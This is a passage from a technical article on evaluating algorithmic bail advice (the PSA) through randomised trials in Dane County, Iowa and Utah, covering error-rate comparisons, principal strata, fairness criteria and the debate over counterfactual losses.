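The formula treats each case as a separate piece of information. That is roughly right when the experiment randomises individual cases, because a lenient judge then decides cases in both groups and the leniency cancels out. If the experiment randomises whole judges instead, a lenient judge raises the release rate of only one group, and a hundred more cases from that judge add much less information than the first hundred did.

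The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of all variation in the outcome that lies between decision-makers. If each decides m cases, the trial needs more cases than one that randomises case by case, by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose a trial has 40 decision-makers with 100 cases each and ρ = 0.02, so that only 2 per cent of the variation lies between decision-makers. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98, which makes the 4,000 cases equivalent to about 1,340 independent ones. Collecting more cases from the same people adds little. With 1,000 cases each, the trial's 40,000 cases are equivalent to about 1,900, and no number of cases could bring the total above 40 / 0.02 = 2,000 without more decision-makers. In the Philadelphia experiment, the same ρ would have made the 16 judges' 1,920 or so cases equivalent to fewer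 than 600 independent ones.

Trial designers have to weigh this loss of information against the benefit of keeping the advice out of the control cases.

### The trials in Iowa and Utah

Since one county hears too few cases, the natural remedy is to run the same trial in several. The Access to Justice Lab did this, but state politicians cut the Iowa trials short. Legislators added a clause to a budget bill, and the clause would have banned the PSA from July 2018, according to Bleeding Heartland's *Reynolds, GOP killed way to reduce racial, economic disparities in Iowa courts*. Governor Kim Reynolds vetoed the clause but told state agencies to stop taking part after 31 December. Iowa Public Radio (2018) reported that her order left the Lab without the four years of data it needed, two for assigning cases and two for following them up.

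Griffin and colleagues found no credible evidence in the early figures that the PSA raised or lowered jail time, missed court dates or new crimes. They had to replace their first report within three weeks because of anomalies in the data, though the conclusions stayed the same. The team declined to endorse these figures, which provide almost no evidence about the PSA. The loss was considerable, because two full years at the Polk County court's early pace would have brought roughly 20,000 cases, enough to detect an effect of about 1.8 percentage points at Dane County's base rate.

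Utah's trial got further. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 first arrests from four counties, where chance determined for each defendant whether judges would see the PSA. There was no hearing at this stage. Judges read the charges, a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and any criminal history they chose to look up, then entered a decision online. The paper uses the data to illustrate a new method of weighing decisions and does not give the overall effects, but the percentages it reports for each combination of recommendation and decision imply the following:

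| Utah, first arrests | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 18% | 24% |
| The same, where the PSA recommended release | 20% | 28% |
| The same, where it did not | 15% | 16% |
| New crime within two years | 16% | 17% |

The PSA recommended release for about two-thirds of defendants, far more than the judges released, so nearly all its influence was towards leniency. Releases rose by about 5 percentage points with the PSA (confidence interval 3.7 to 6.9), a rise that chance is unlikely to explain. New crimes were 0.8 points more frequent, but the interval ran from a fall of 0.6 to a rise of 2.3. These results are very close to the worked example, in which about 5 per cent of decisions change, the outcome moves by about a point, and 5,000 cases per group are too few to distinguish that point from zero. At Utah's lower base rate, it would take about 21,000.

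### Reading a null result

Whether Utah's figures are good depends on the court's aims. Utah State Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions* gives these as reducing missed court dates, new crimes, violent crimes and days in jail, or at least reducing some of them without increasing the others. A non-significant difference does not show that an outcome did not increase, because any tool would pass that test in a small enough trial. The court has to decide in advance how large an increase it could tolerate, then check that the confidence interval excludes an increase that large. Utah's figures for new crimes would meet a tolerance of three points but not two.

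The Dane County commissioner's decisions changed, so the null result on outcomes can't mean that he ignored the PSA. The result also doesn't show how the PSA would perform where bail has more influence on behaviour, or with a judge who responds to it differently. Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* reports the finding and states that commissioners may still use the scores.

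Decisions can also improve without any effect on outcomes. Suppose that, because of the advice, a judge releases ten people without cash bail who would have stayed out of trouble either way. The judge has avoided ten needless demands for money, but the number of new crimes does not change. A count of days in jail might show the benefit if those ten could not have paid, though in Dane County that count did not fall significantly either. But the count would miss the harm to people who could pay bail and went home poorer, and it counts every day in jail equally, whether or not holding the person prevented a crime.

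## How can one tell whether decisions became more correct?

Decisions can improve without changing crime rates, so researchers have to score the decisions directly to count those improvements. Ben-Michael and colleagues published a method for doing this in September 2025 and applied it to the Dane County data.

They compare each decision with Y(0), the arrestee's conduct if released. Two possible decisions and two kinds of arrestee give four cells, which statisticians call a confusion matrix:

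| | Signature bond, D = 0 | Cash bail, D = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay out of trouble if released, Y(0) = 0 | True negative: loss 0 | False positive: loss ℓ |
| Would commit a new crime if released, Y(0) = 1 | False negative: loss 1 | True positive: loss 0 |

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" come from medical testing, where a positive result means the test found the disease. Here cash bail is the positive decision, so a false positive is needless bail and a false negative is a release that ends in harm. The false negative proportion is the number of false negatives divided by the total number of cases, and the false positive proportion is the number of false positives divided by the same total.

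The loss ratio, ℓ, is how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative. If ℓ is 0.1, ten needless demands for bail are as bad as one release followed by a new crime. If ℓ is 2, one needless demand is twice as bad as such a release. The right value depends on how much a court or legislature cares about each kind of harm, so it cannot be determined from data.

Classification risk combines the two mistakes into one number:

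R = false negative proportion + ℓ × false positive proportion

A judge who makes 14 false negatives and 6 false positives in 100 cases has a risk of 0.20 if ℓ is 1 and 0.17 if ℓ is 0.5. When ℓ is 1, the risk is the error rate, the share of decisions that are wrong.

### Why the difference can be known when neither risk can

In the first-year data of Imai and colleagues, the commissioner heard 948 cases with the PSA. In 202 of them he gave a signature bond to someone who then committed a new crime, so the false negative proportion is 21.3 per cent. He required cash bail in 243 cases, and because of selective labels, anywhere from none to all of those could be false positives. The error rate could therefore be anywhere from 21 to 47 per cent with the PSA and, by the same reasoning, from 22 to 48 per cent without it.

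These ranges overlap almost completely, yet the trial can still estimate the difference between the two error rates. The proof has four steps.

1. Everyone who would stay out of trouble if released gets either a signature bond or cash bail. The first outcome is a true negative and the second a false positive, so these two proportions add up to Pr(Y(0) = 0), the share of arrestees who are harmless in this sense.
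2. Random assignment makes this share, though unknown, the same in both groups, apart from chance differences.
3. Since true negatives and false positives have the same total in both groups, a rise in true negatives means an equal fall in false positives.
4. The court's records reveal the true negatives, who are the people released without a later arrest. The change in true negatives therefore gives the change in false positives, with the sign reversed.

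The difference in risk is then

R(with advice) − R(without) = change in false negatives − ℓ × change in true negatives

where both changes are in proportions of all cases. Suppose a judge releases 50 harmless people per 100 cases without the advice and 55 with it. If 60 of every 100 arrestees are harmless, needless bail falls from 10 cases to 5. If 70 are harmless, it falls from 20 to 15. The fall is 5 either way.

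Step 4 relies on the exclusion restriction, which requires that a released person's conduct reveal Y(0) whether or not the commissioner had the printout. The proof also requires that advice in one case not change decisions in others. It assumes nothing about how judges decide, so the subtraction still works if they rely on unrecorded information. Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest that researchers could also use the framework to compare judges with one another, which would work in courts that assign cases to judges at random.

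Setting the loss of correct decisions to zero is a simplification, because bail is also a burden for people who would have offended. In an appendix to the 2024 preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the proof also works with a separate loss in each of the four cells. Suppose a false negative has a loss of 1, a false positive 0.6 and a true positive 0.2. The comparison then favours the same side as it would if true positives had zero loss and the loss ratio were 0.6 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.75. Counting the burden of bail on everyone therefore has the same effect as raising the loss ratio.

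### The Dane County counts

To apply the formula, an analyst gives each case a score W of 1 if the judge released the person and a new crime followed, −ℓ if the judge released the person and none followed, and 0 if the judge set bail. A group's average score equals its risk minus ℓ times the unknown share of harmless people. That share is the same in both groups, so subtracting one average from the other gives the difference in risk.

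The counts for new crimes that Imai and colleagues report are:

| | With the PSA (948 cases) | Without it (943 cases) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, new crime | 202 (21.3%) | 211 (22.4%) | −1.1 |
| Released, no new crime | 503 (53.1%) | 494 (52.4%) | +0.7 |
| Cash bail | 243 (25.6%) | 238 (25.2%) | +0.4 |

False negatives fell by 1.1 points and false positives by 0.7. If both kinds of error count equally, the error rate fell by 1.7 points, calculated before rounding, or about one fewer wrong decision in every 58 cases. The standard error, which measures how much such an estimate varies by chance, is 3.7 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 9.0 points to a rise of 5.5, so these counts are compatible with the PSA either helping considerably or doing harm.

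A trial of this size had little chance of detecting an improvement. The commissioner's decision matched the recommendation on bail in 69.9 per cent of cases when he had not seen it and in 75.5 per cent when he had. If the PSA moved decisions only towards its recommendations, it changed about 5.6 per cent of them. The error rate would then have fallen by at most 5.6 points if every change was right, and by only 1.1 points if three in five were right and the rest wrong. With a standard error of 3.7 points, the trial had 80 per cent power only for a change of about 10 points or more. With the full trial's estimated 2,750 cases per group, the smallest change detectable with that power would still be about 6 points.

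### The revised data

For their 2025 paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues used what they call a "slightly updated" version of the same 1,891 cases. They also adjusted for age, sex, race, charges, criminal history and the PSA's scores.

The adjustment starts with two statistical models, one predicting whether the judge sets bail and the other whether a released person commits a new crime. Together they give a predicted score m(z, X) for a person with characteristics X, with the advice (z = 1) or without it (z = 0). The analyst then corrects the predictions with what actually happened, averaging over all cases

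m(z, X) + 2 × (W − m(z, X))

where the second term counts only for cases that really were in group z. The 2 is there because each case had a one-in-two chance of being in that group. Since the researchers know this chance, a poor model does not bias the result in a large sample, while a good one reduces the standard error. The same approach can be used for data without randomisation, but then the analyst has to estimate each case's chance of coming with advice and assume that no unrecorded factor influenced it.

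Shin, in *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, gives the numbers behind the paper's charts. The table sets them beside the results from the earlier counts, with standard errors in brackets:

| Change with the PSA, in points | Earlier counts | Revised data | Revised data, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives | −1.1 (1.9) | +1.9 (1.8) | +1.8 (1.8) |
| False positives | −0.7 (2.3) | +2.3 (2.3) | +2.4 (2.2) |
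| Error rate, equal losses | −1.7 (3.7) | +4.2 (3.6) | +4.2 (3.6) |

The adjustment made almost no difference, but the revision reversed the sign of the estimate. The revision changed some outcomes more than others. The share of cases with a new crime fell from 28 to 25 per cent, and the share with a missed court date fell from 30 to 18 per cent. The decisions stayed the same, with 705 releases in each group. When the number of releases is equal, each extra released person who offends means one fewer released person who does not. If both kinds of error are weighted equally, any change in the recorded crimes of released people therefore counts about twice in the error rate. A revision of 3 points in the false negatives moved the estimate by 6 points.

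Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. Ben-Michael and colleagues correctly conclude that the PSA did not significantly improve the commissioner's decisions, but they go too far in describing the error rate as "unchanged". The interval around the adjusted estimate runs from about 3 fewer wrong decisions per 100 to 11 more. This makes a large improvement unlikely, though the earlier counts would have allowed an improvement of 9 points. Shin warns that the data are interim and serve "only to illustrate methods, not to draw substantive conclusions".

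The paper also finds no significant change in the error rate, false negatives or false positives among white, non-white, male or female arrestees. The preprint reports the same for missed court dates and new violent crimes. These results are weak evidence that the PSA affects all groups alike, because the estimates are imprecise. For women, for example, the standard error of the change in the error rate is roughly 8 points.

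Because the county stored the recommendation in every case, researchers can also check whether the commissioner overrode it in the right cases. When the PSA recommended cash bail, he released 57 per cent of people without seeing the recommendation and 48 per cent after seeing it. When it recommended release, the figures were 85 and 89 per cent. If the PSA had helped him tell good recommendations from bad ones, he would mainly have stopped releasing people who would have offended, while still releasing those for whom it wrongly recommended bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear sign of this.

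### When the answer depends on the loss ratio

If advice reduces both kinds of mistake, it lowers the risk at any loss ratio. Often, though, it makes a judge more lenient or stricter overall, which reduces one mistake and increases the other. Suppose that with advice a judge releases 8 more people in every 100 cases, of whom 6 are harmless and 2 commit new crimes. The difference in risk, per 100 cases, is

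2 − 6ℓ

which is zero when ℓ is one third. Someone who thinks that a needless demand for bail is more than a third as bad as a release followed by a new crime should want the judge to have the advice. Someone who thinks it is less bad than that should not. They can agree on every number in the trial and still reach opposite conclusions.

Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore repeat the significance test over a range of loss ratios. At each ratio, they test whether they can reject the hypothesis that the judge alone does at least as well as the judge with advice, and then whether they can reject the reverse. In a 2025 talk, they sort the ratios into three categories: prefer the advice, prefer the judge alone, or ambiguous.

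In the example, suppose the trial has 5,000 cases in each group and the judge alone makes 21 false negatives and 53 true negatives per 100 cases, about as in Dane County. With one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, the results are:

| Loss ratio | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.09 | Judge alone is better |
| 0.09 to 0.71 | Ambiguous |
| Above 0.71 | Judge with advice is better |

A reader who has a view on the loss ratio can look up the result for that ratio without accepting the researchers' view. The ambiguous range extends well beyond the break-even point of one third because the test allows for chance. A larger trial would narrow the range. The method does not stop someone from looking at the results first and then arguing for a ratio at which they are significant. A court that intends to act on a trial should settle on a ratio, or a narrow range, beforehand.

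Dane County's interim data do not show whether judges decide better with or without the PSA at any ratio. At every ratio, the PSA looks slightly better in the earlier counts and worse in the revised data. The estimated difference is at most 0.6 standard errors in the earlier counts and 1.2 in the revised data, below the threshold of about 1.6 for a one-sided test.

### Judging a decision by Y(0) alone

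Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their framework uses only one potential outcome to judge a decision, although whether the decision was right may depend on both. If someone would commit a new crime on a signature bond, the method counts cash bail as correct, even if the person would commit the same crime after paying it.

Adding ℓ to every score W makes this easier to see, and it leaves the difference in risk unchanged because both groups' averages rise equally. A harmless release now scores 0, a release followed by a new crime scores 1 + ℓ, and cash bail scores ℓ, whoever receives it and whatever they do afterwards. The calculation therefore leaves out crimes committed by people on cash bail. In the earlier Dane County counts, 110 of the 481 people given cash bail committed a new crime before their case ended. If bail never causes crime, all 110 would also have offended on a signature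 bond. The method then counts bail as the right decision for each of them, although it did not prevent the crime. The plain comparison of outcomes includes these crimes, which is a good reason to report both analyses.

Releases have a similar problem. About 22 per cent of cases were false negatives, but Imai and colleagues estimate that only about 5 per cent of cases were preventable. If that is roughly right, most of the people whose release the method counts as a mistake would have committed a crime even if the commissioner had set bail, though he may still have predicted their conduct wrongly.

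Focusing on Y(0) makes the proof possible. Koch and Imai (2025) show in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* that, even when the decision is as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics, researchers can compare the risks of any two ways of deciding only if the loss is additive. An additive loss is a sum of terms that each depend on a single potential outcome. (It may also include a term that the decision does not affect, which cancels out in the comparison.) The loss used for Dane County is additive, but it would not be if it included an extra penalty for releasing someone whom bail would have stopped, because that penalty depends on what the same person would do under both decisions, and nobody can observe both.

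Koch and Imai also prove that, with only two possible decisions, every additive loss ranks ways of deciding in the same order as some ordinary loss based on the decision and the observed outcome. Scoring bail at a flat ℓ is one example. With three options, such as release, supervision and detention, an additive loss can, for example, include the harm of detaining someone for whom supervision would have been enough, which no loss based only on observed outcomes can do.

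If a stricter decision never causes a crime that a more lenient one would have avoided, every loss for a yes-or-no outcome can be written in additive form, so the restriction to additive losses no longer rules any out. Imai and colleagues make this assumption for Dane County, but they also need another one because the trial did not randomise bail.

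## Does the advice change decisions in the cases where the decision matters?

Cash bail prevents a crime only if the arrestee would commit one on a signature bond but not on bail. For everyone else, the judge's choice affects their money and liberty but not the amount of crime. Imai and colleagues therefore classify arrestees by both potential outcomes, Y(0) on a signature bond and Y(1) on bail, and estimate how the advice changes decisions for each type. Statisticians call these types principal strata.

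### Safe, preventable and risky cases

A case is safe if the arrestee would not commit a crime under either decision, so Y(0) and Y(1) are both 0. It is preventable if the arrestee would commit a crime when released but not when given bail, so Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0. It is risky if the arrestee would commit a crime under either decision, so both are 1.

That leaves people who would commit a crime only if the judge set bail. The assumption that stricter bail never causes misconduct rules them out:

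Y(1) ≤ Y(0) in every case

This assumption is called monotonicity. Imai and colleagues justify it on the grounds that people in custody have little opportunity to commit a crime or miss a court date, but they acknowledge that it could fail if raising the bail money puts someone under financial strain that leads to a crime. Their paper *Triage Score* drops the assumption and calls such cases "backlash". The Utah data in that paper do not rule them out. Among people for whom the PSA recommended release but the judge did not see it, 14.0 per cent of those given bail committed a new crime, compared with 9.8 per cent of those released. The more likely explanation is that judges set bail for riskier people, but some backlash would produce the same pattern.

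The effect of the advice on decisions within a type, which Imai and colleagues call an average principal causal effect, is

E[D(1) − D(0) | type]

Helpful advice makes judges more likely to require bail in preventable cases, where bail stops a crime, and less likely to require it in safe cases, where bail is needless. In risky cases, where bail does not deter the person, whether advice should make bail more or less likely depends on the burden that holding such people places on society.

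Suppose that 100 arrestees include 70 safe, 10 preventable and 20 risky people, and that the advice leads the judge to release 3 more safe people and set bail for 3 more preventable ones:

| Type | People | Bail without advice | Bail with advice | Crimes without advice | Crimes with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 70 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Preventable | 10 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Risky | 20 | 12 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
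| All | 100 | 30 | 30 | 26 | 23 |

The advice averts 3 crimes, but a comparison of overall bail rates would show no effect because the judge sets bail for 30 people with or without it. The advice lowers the bail rate by 3/70, or about 0.04, in safe cases, raises it by 3/10 in preventable cases and doesn't change it in risky cases.

Imai and colleagues derive these effects from quantities in the court's records, divided by the share of each type. Only preventable people change their conduct in response to the decision, so the fall in crime gives the extra bail among them:

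preventable: (0.26 − 0.23) / (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.3

Here 0.26 and 0.23 are the crime rates without and with the advice. The denominator is Pr(Y(0) = 1) − Pr(Y(1) = 1), the share of preventable people. Under monotonicity, anyone who is released and commits no crime must be safe, and there are 56 such people without the advice and 59 with it. Anyone who commits a crime on bail must be risky, and there are 12 in both groups. So

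safe: (0.56 − 0.59) / 0.70 = −3/70

risky: (0.12 − 0.12) / 0.20 = 0

Classification risk would be the same if the judge had set bail for 3 more risky people instead of 3 more preventable ones. The error rate would still fall from 28 to 22 per 100, but the advice would avert no crimes.

### Signs and bounds

Given monotonicity and the exclusion restriction, randomisation is enough to estimate the numerators in these formulas. The denominators are unknown because nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, but they are positive, so each effect has the same sign as its numerator. For preventable cases, the sign adds no information to the plain comparison, because it is the opposite of the sign of the effect on crime in that comparison.

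The trial also limits how large each type can be. In the example, the records with the advice show 59 people who were released and committed no crime, so at least 59 people are safe. The records without the advice show 26 crimes, so at most 74 are. The same reasoning applied to the first-year Dane County counts for new crimes gives these bounds:

| Type | Share of cases | Effect of the PSA on the use of cash bail, in points |
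|---|---|---|
| Safe | 53% to 72% | −1.3 to −0.9 |
| Preventable | 1% to 41% | +1.6 to +100 |
| Risky | 6% to 27% | +1.4 to +6.5 |

The bounds are narrow for safe cases but too wide to be useful for preventable ones, the group that matters most for crime. They also don't account for chance variation. The second row is based on a 0.7-point fall in crime with a standard error of about 2, so even the sign of the change is uncertain. The later revision of the data reverses the sign for safe cases.

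### When the researcher sees what the judge saw

To estimate the effects themselves, Imai and colleagues add an assumption called unconfoundedness. Among people with the same recorded characteristics and the same provision of advice, they assume that the judge's decision is unrelated to how those people would behave under each possible decision. The crime rate among those released then estimates what the rate would be if everyone in that group were released, and the rate among those given bail estimates what it would be if everyone were given bail.

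Suppose there are two equally common kinds of file. With the first kind, 20 per cent of released people and 15 per cent of those on bail commit a crime, so 5 per cent are preventable, 15 per cent risky and 80 per cent safe. With the second kind, the crime rates are 40 and 25 per cent, so 15 per cent are preventable, 25 per cent risky and 60 per cent safe. Overall, 10 per cent are again preventable, 20 per cent risky and 70 per cent safe.

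The effect on preventable cases is then a weighted average of the effects on the two kinds of file. The second kind contains three times as many preventable cases as the first, so it gets three times the weight. If the advice lowers the use of bail by 4 points for the first kind and raises it by 4 for the second, the effect on preventable cases is (−4 + 3 × 4) / 4 = +2 points. The same calculation with the shares for safe and risky cases gives about −0.6 points for safe cases and +1 for risky ones.

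The data can sometimes show that the assumptions are false. If people on bail commit more crimes than released people with the same file, the estimated share of preventable cases is negative, so either monotonicity or unconfoundedness must be false. A positive share does not prove that both assumptions hold.

Unconfoundedness is a strong assumption for Dane County, where the data omit the police officer's affidavit and what the commissioner heard at the hearing. In *Reply to the discussants of "Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making"* (2023), Imai, Jiang and colleagues report that they were collecting hearing transcripts to fill this gap.

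Conditions are better in Utah because judges there decided without a hearing. The researchers obtained the documents the judges had read and used an open-source language model to turn the text into numbers that a statistical model could adjust for. That makes the assumption plausible, though the documents would not show what a judge remembered about a defendant from an earlier case.

Imai and colleagues tested how much their Dane County results depend on unconfoundedness. Their model gives each case two unobserved values, one for how strict the judge is inclined to be and one for how strict a decision would have to be to prevent misconduct. Recorded characteristics explain part of each value. The correlation between the unexplained parts, ρ, is zero if unconfoundedness holds and positive if the judge tends to be stricter with people who are riskier for reasons missing from the data.

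The researchers have to choose ρ, then check whether the estimated effects change with it. They tried 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 and got largely similar results, except that the estimates for women became very imprecise at the higher values. This gives only limited reassurance, because at 0.3 the unexplained parts share just 9 per cent of their variation, and the share could be higher if a commissioner learned a lot from the hearing.

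### Suggestive findings by sex and race

The Dane County analysis has four types of case because it separates small from large cash bail. Small bail is enough to prevent misconduct in "easily preventable" cases, while "preventable" cases need large bail. For missed court dates, an estimated 67 per cent of cases were safe, 6 per cent easily preventable, 7 per cent preventable and 20 per cent risky.

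Across all arrestees, the PSA had little effect on decisions in any of the four types when the outcome was a missed court date or a new crime. Imai and colleagues found differences when they separated men from women. The PSA seemed to make the commissioner more lenient with women of every type, which suggests that it did not help him tell safe women from risky ones. With men, when the outcome was violent crime, it seemed to make him stricter in the cases that were not safe and to change little in the safe ones, as the PSA's designers would want.

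The raw counts show how thin this evidence is:

| Share given signature bonds | Without the PSA | With the PSA | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (400 cases) | 79% | 84% | +4.7 |
| Men (1,491 cases) | 74% | 72% | −1.9 |
| Non-white men (734 cases) | 71% | 70% | −1.2 |
| White men (757 cases) | 76% | 73% | −2.4 |

The gap between women and men grew from 5 to 12 points, but the standard error of that growth is 4.5 points, so chance could account for it.

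Whether a wider gap is unfair depends on the standard. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, propose that a decision is fair if people of the same type have the same chance of each decision, whatever their sex or race:

Pr(D = 1 | type, group) = Pr(D = 1 | type)

Many other fairness criteria compare people with the same observed outcome, which the decision itself may have changed. For example, among people on bail who commit no crime, some are safe and didn't need bail, while others are preventable cases whom bail kept from committing one. A comparison based on observed outcomes treats both groups alike. Principal fairness also differs from criteria based on how the decision would change if the person's race or sex were different, because it concerns the effects of the decision, not of race or sex.

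By this standard, the commissioner was already more likely to require cash bail from men than from women of the same type, and the PSA appeared to widen the difference. For violent crime, the increase was statistically significant among all types except safe cases. Imai and colleagues found no significant change in the difference between white and non-white men.

These findings should carry little weight. They come from interim data with few women and few violent crimes, depend on unconfoundedness, and include 24 fairness comparisons across two attributes, three outcomes and four types. In the same data, the PSA appears to have made decisions stricter for people aged 29 to 35 and more lenient for those aged 46 or over. This pattern has no obvious explanation and may well be due to chance.

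### Should both potential outcomes count?

Imai and colleagues presented their method to the Royal Statistical Society in 2022, and several statisticians objected to the types themselves. Philip Dawid argued that the practical questions for the court are whether to show the judge the PSA and how the judge should use the available information. He thought that simply comparing decisions and outcomes was enough to answer the first question. Imai and colleagues replied that such a comparison could show stricter decisions and fewer crimes without revealing that many of the stricter decisions were unnecessary.

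The reply is right about a bare count of crimes, but a comparison that gives suitable weights to both decisions and crimes can account for needless bail. Suppose a court assigns a loss of 1 to each crime and 0.5 to each safe person given bail. In the example, the loss without the advice is 26 + 14 × 0.5 = 33, and with it 23 + 11 × 0.5 = 28.5, an improvement of 4.5. Computing it this way requires knowing who is safe. But the following scores use only what the records show:

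| What the records show | Score | People without advice | People with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, no crime | 0 | 56 | 59 |
| Released, crime | 1.5 | 14 | 11 |
| Bail, no crime | 0.5 | 18 | 18 |
| Bail, crime | 1.5 | 12 | 12 |
| Total loss | | 48 | 43.5 |

The totals differ, but the improvement is again 4.5. Koch and Imai's results imply that such an equivalent always exists when there are two possible decisions and monotonicity holds. The trial can then compare the judge with and without advice on either loss, without assuming unconfoundedness. So Dawid's approach is enough to decide whether to show the PSA. The types still help a court choose the scores, since few people would think of giving a crime after release a score of 1.5 without first considering whom bail harms needlessly.

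Stensrud, Didelez and Sarvet (2023), in *Discussion of 'Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making'*, object that the effects within types rest on assumptions "for which we cannot ever obtain empirical evidence". They suggest measuring events that happen under a single decision, such as "failed detention", where the judge makes the strict decision and the person commits a crime anyway. Imai and colleagues answer that if the person would have committed a crime under any decision, it is unclear in what sense the detention failed. They add that the study design guarantees the exclusion restriction and that knowledge of the courts supports monotonicity. The claim about the design is too strong for Dane County, because the pretrial office there used the printout to set supervision levels.

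A later objection concerns whether such preferences make sense at all. *Russian roulette* (2024), by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, imagines someone who must fire one of two guns at themselves, each with one bullet. One gun has six chambers and the other seven, so the second is plainly safer. Now suppose a utility gives 1 point for choosing the six-chamber gun when only that gun would have spared the person, and half a point for choosing the seven-chamber gun when only that one would have. If the two outcomes are independent, the expected scores are

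six chambers: 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42

seven chambers: ½ × 1/6 × 6/7 = 3/42

The gun that is more likely to kill has the higher utility. Gelman and Mikhaeil fix this by replacing each fixed outcome with its probability before applying the utility, which is then higher for the safer gun.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same numbers look reasonable in a bail hearing. Suppose release leads to a new crime with probability 1/6 and bail with probability 1/7. If the outcomes are independent, bail prevents a crime in 14 per cent of cases and causes one in 12 per cent. A court that considers causing a crime twice as bad as failing to prevent one could sensibly prefer release. They also prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, as long as the options being ranked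 include what would have happened under the other decisions. Finally, they show that the remedy of using probabilities is ambiguous, because two ways of writing the same utility can lead to opposite recommendations.

Their proof answers the charge of incoherence, but a court would still have to know how the two outcomes are related, which no trial reveals. Under monotonicity, the same crime rates mean that bail prevents a crime in 1/6 − 1/7, or 2.4 per cent, of cases and never causes one, so bail is the better choice under the same utility. The recommendation depends entirely on whether the outcomes are independent or monotone, and the crime rates are compatible with both.

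An arrestee may also have no fixed type, because their conduct after release could depend on a chance meeting. "Preventable" would then describe a probability rather than a fact about the person. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) accepts Dawid's view that universal determinism is an unwarranted assumption, and develops an account of counterfactuals that does not assume it. For Koch and colleagues, whether types are fixed does not affect coherence, because fixed and random outcomes can produce the same distribution across a population.

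The choice of loss matters more in practice when the judge has more than two options. In Utah, for example, judges could release someone, set low or high bail, or order them held without bail. Randomising the advice is then no longer enough for every additive loss. Imai and colleagues explain in *Triage Score* that, in general, researchers need unconfoundedness even to compare the judge with and without the advice.

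## How much of a decision is due to the advice, and how much to the person's own judgement?

Agreement with an algorithm doesn't show that it influenced the decision, because the person might have decided the same way without it. The Dane County commissioner's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in about 70 per cent of the cases where the commissioner did not see it. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0.

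### Ignore, comply, defy or change

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, a paper they last revised in November 2026, describe influence more exactly. For each case they ask what the decision-maker would do after a recommendation to release, after no recommendation, and after a recommendation to set bail. With two possible decisions each time, there are eight patterns, which they group into four response types:

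| Response type | Advised to release | No advice | Advised to set bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Release | Release | Release |
| Ignore | Bail | Bail | Bail |
| Comply | Release | Release | Bail |
| Comply | Release | Bail | Bail |
| Defy | Bail | Release | Release |
| Defy | Bail | Bail | Release |
| Change | Bail | Release | Bail |
| Change | Release | Bail | Release |

The type describes how a judge responds to the advice in a single case, so the same judge may ignore the advice about an arrestee they know well and follow it in the next hearing.

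McLaughlin and Spiess then assume that a recommendation can move a decision only towards the recommended action. If D is 1 for bail and 0 for release, this means

D(advised to release) ≤ D(no advice) ≤ D(advised to set bail)

This assumption is also called monotonicity, but it concerns how judges respond to advice, whereas the earlier monotonicity assumption concerned how arrestees respond to bail. It rules out defying and changing. Every case can then be described by what the judge would decide without advice and whether the judge would comply with advice.

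McLaughlin and Spiess argue that the excluded types would usually require a badly designed algorithm or a decision-maker with perverse incentives. In Dane County, the assumption could fail for more ordinary reasons. The printout contained scores as well as a recommendation, so a commissioner who expected a score of 6 and read a 4 might have become more lenient even though the printout recommended bail. A public defender who saw the bail recommendation might also have argued harder for release.

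### What the Dane County counts reveal

Under monotonicity, the trial shows how often the printout changed a decision. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the commissioner set it in 149 of 344 cases without the printout and in 173 of 335 with it. When the PSA recommended release, he released 510 of 599 people without the printout and 543 of 613 with it. These counts, from Ben-Michael and colleagues, imply the following shares:

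| | PSA recommends bail | PSA recommends release |
|---|---|---|
| Decides as recommended, with or without the printout | 43% | 85% |
| Decides as recommended only with the printout | 8% | 3% |
| Decides against the recommendation even with the printout | 48% | 11% |

The middle row contains only cases in which the commissioner complied with the advice, and the bottom row only cases in which he ignored it. The top row mixes the two. If the PSA recommends bail and he would have set bail anyway, nobody can tell whether he would have followed the opposite recommendation. The trial can therefore show the share of decisions that the printout changed, but not the share of cases in which he would have complied.

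Without the monotonicity assumption, the table shows only net changes in decisions. The printout could have changed about half of all decisions and still produced the same counts, if nearly as many moved away from the recommendation as towards it. That is hard to believe, but only that assumption rules it out.

McLaughlin and Spiess distinguish between the decision a person makes when an algorithm is in use but gives no advice on the case at hand, and the decision the same person would make if no algorithm existed. Dane County's control cases, the odd-numbered ones, show the first kind of decision, because the commissioner was reading printouts in the even-numbered cases.

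### Advice as an instrument

Economists call something an instrumental variable, or instrument, if it changes a decision but affects the outcome only through that decision. McLaughlin and Spiess show that recommendations are instruments if they meet this second condition, called the exclusion restriction. A recommendation also depends on the person's record, so people recommended for bail differ from people recommended for release, and these differences could affect their outcomes. Randomising whether the judge sees the recommendation removes this difficulty.

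The instrument makes it possible to estimate what the changed decisions did. If advice moves decisions in only one direction, then

effect of the decision, where advice changed it = effect of advice on outcomes / effect of advice on decisions

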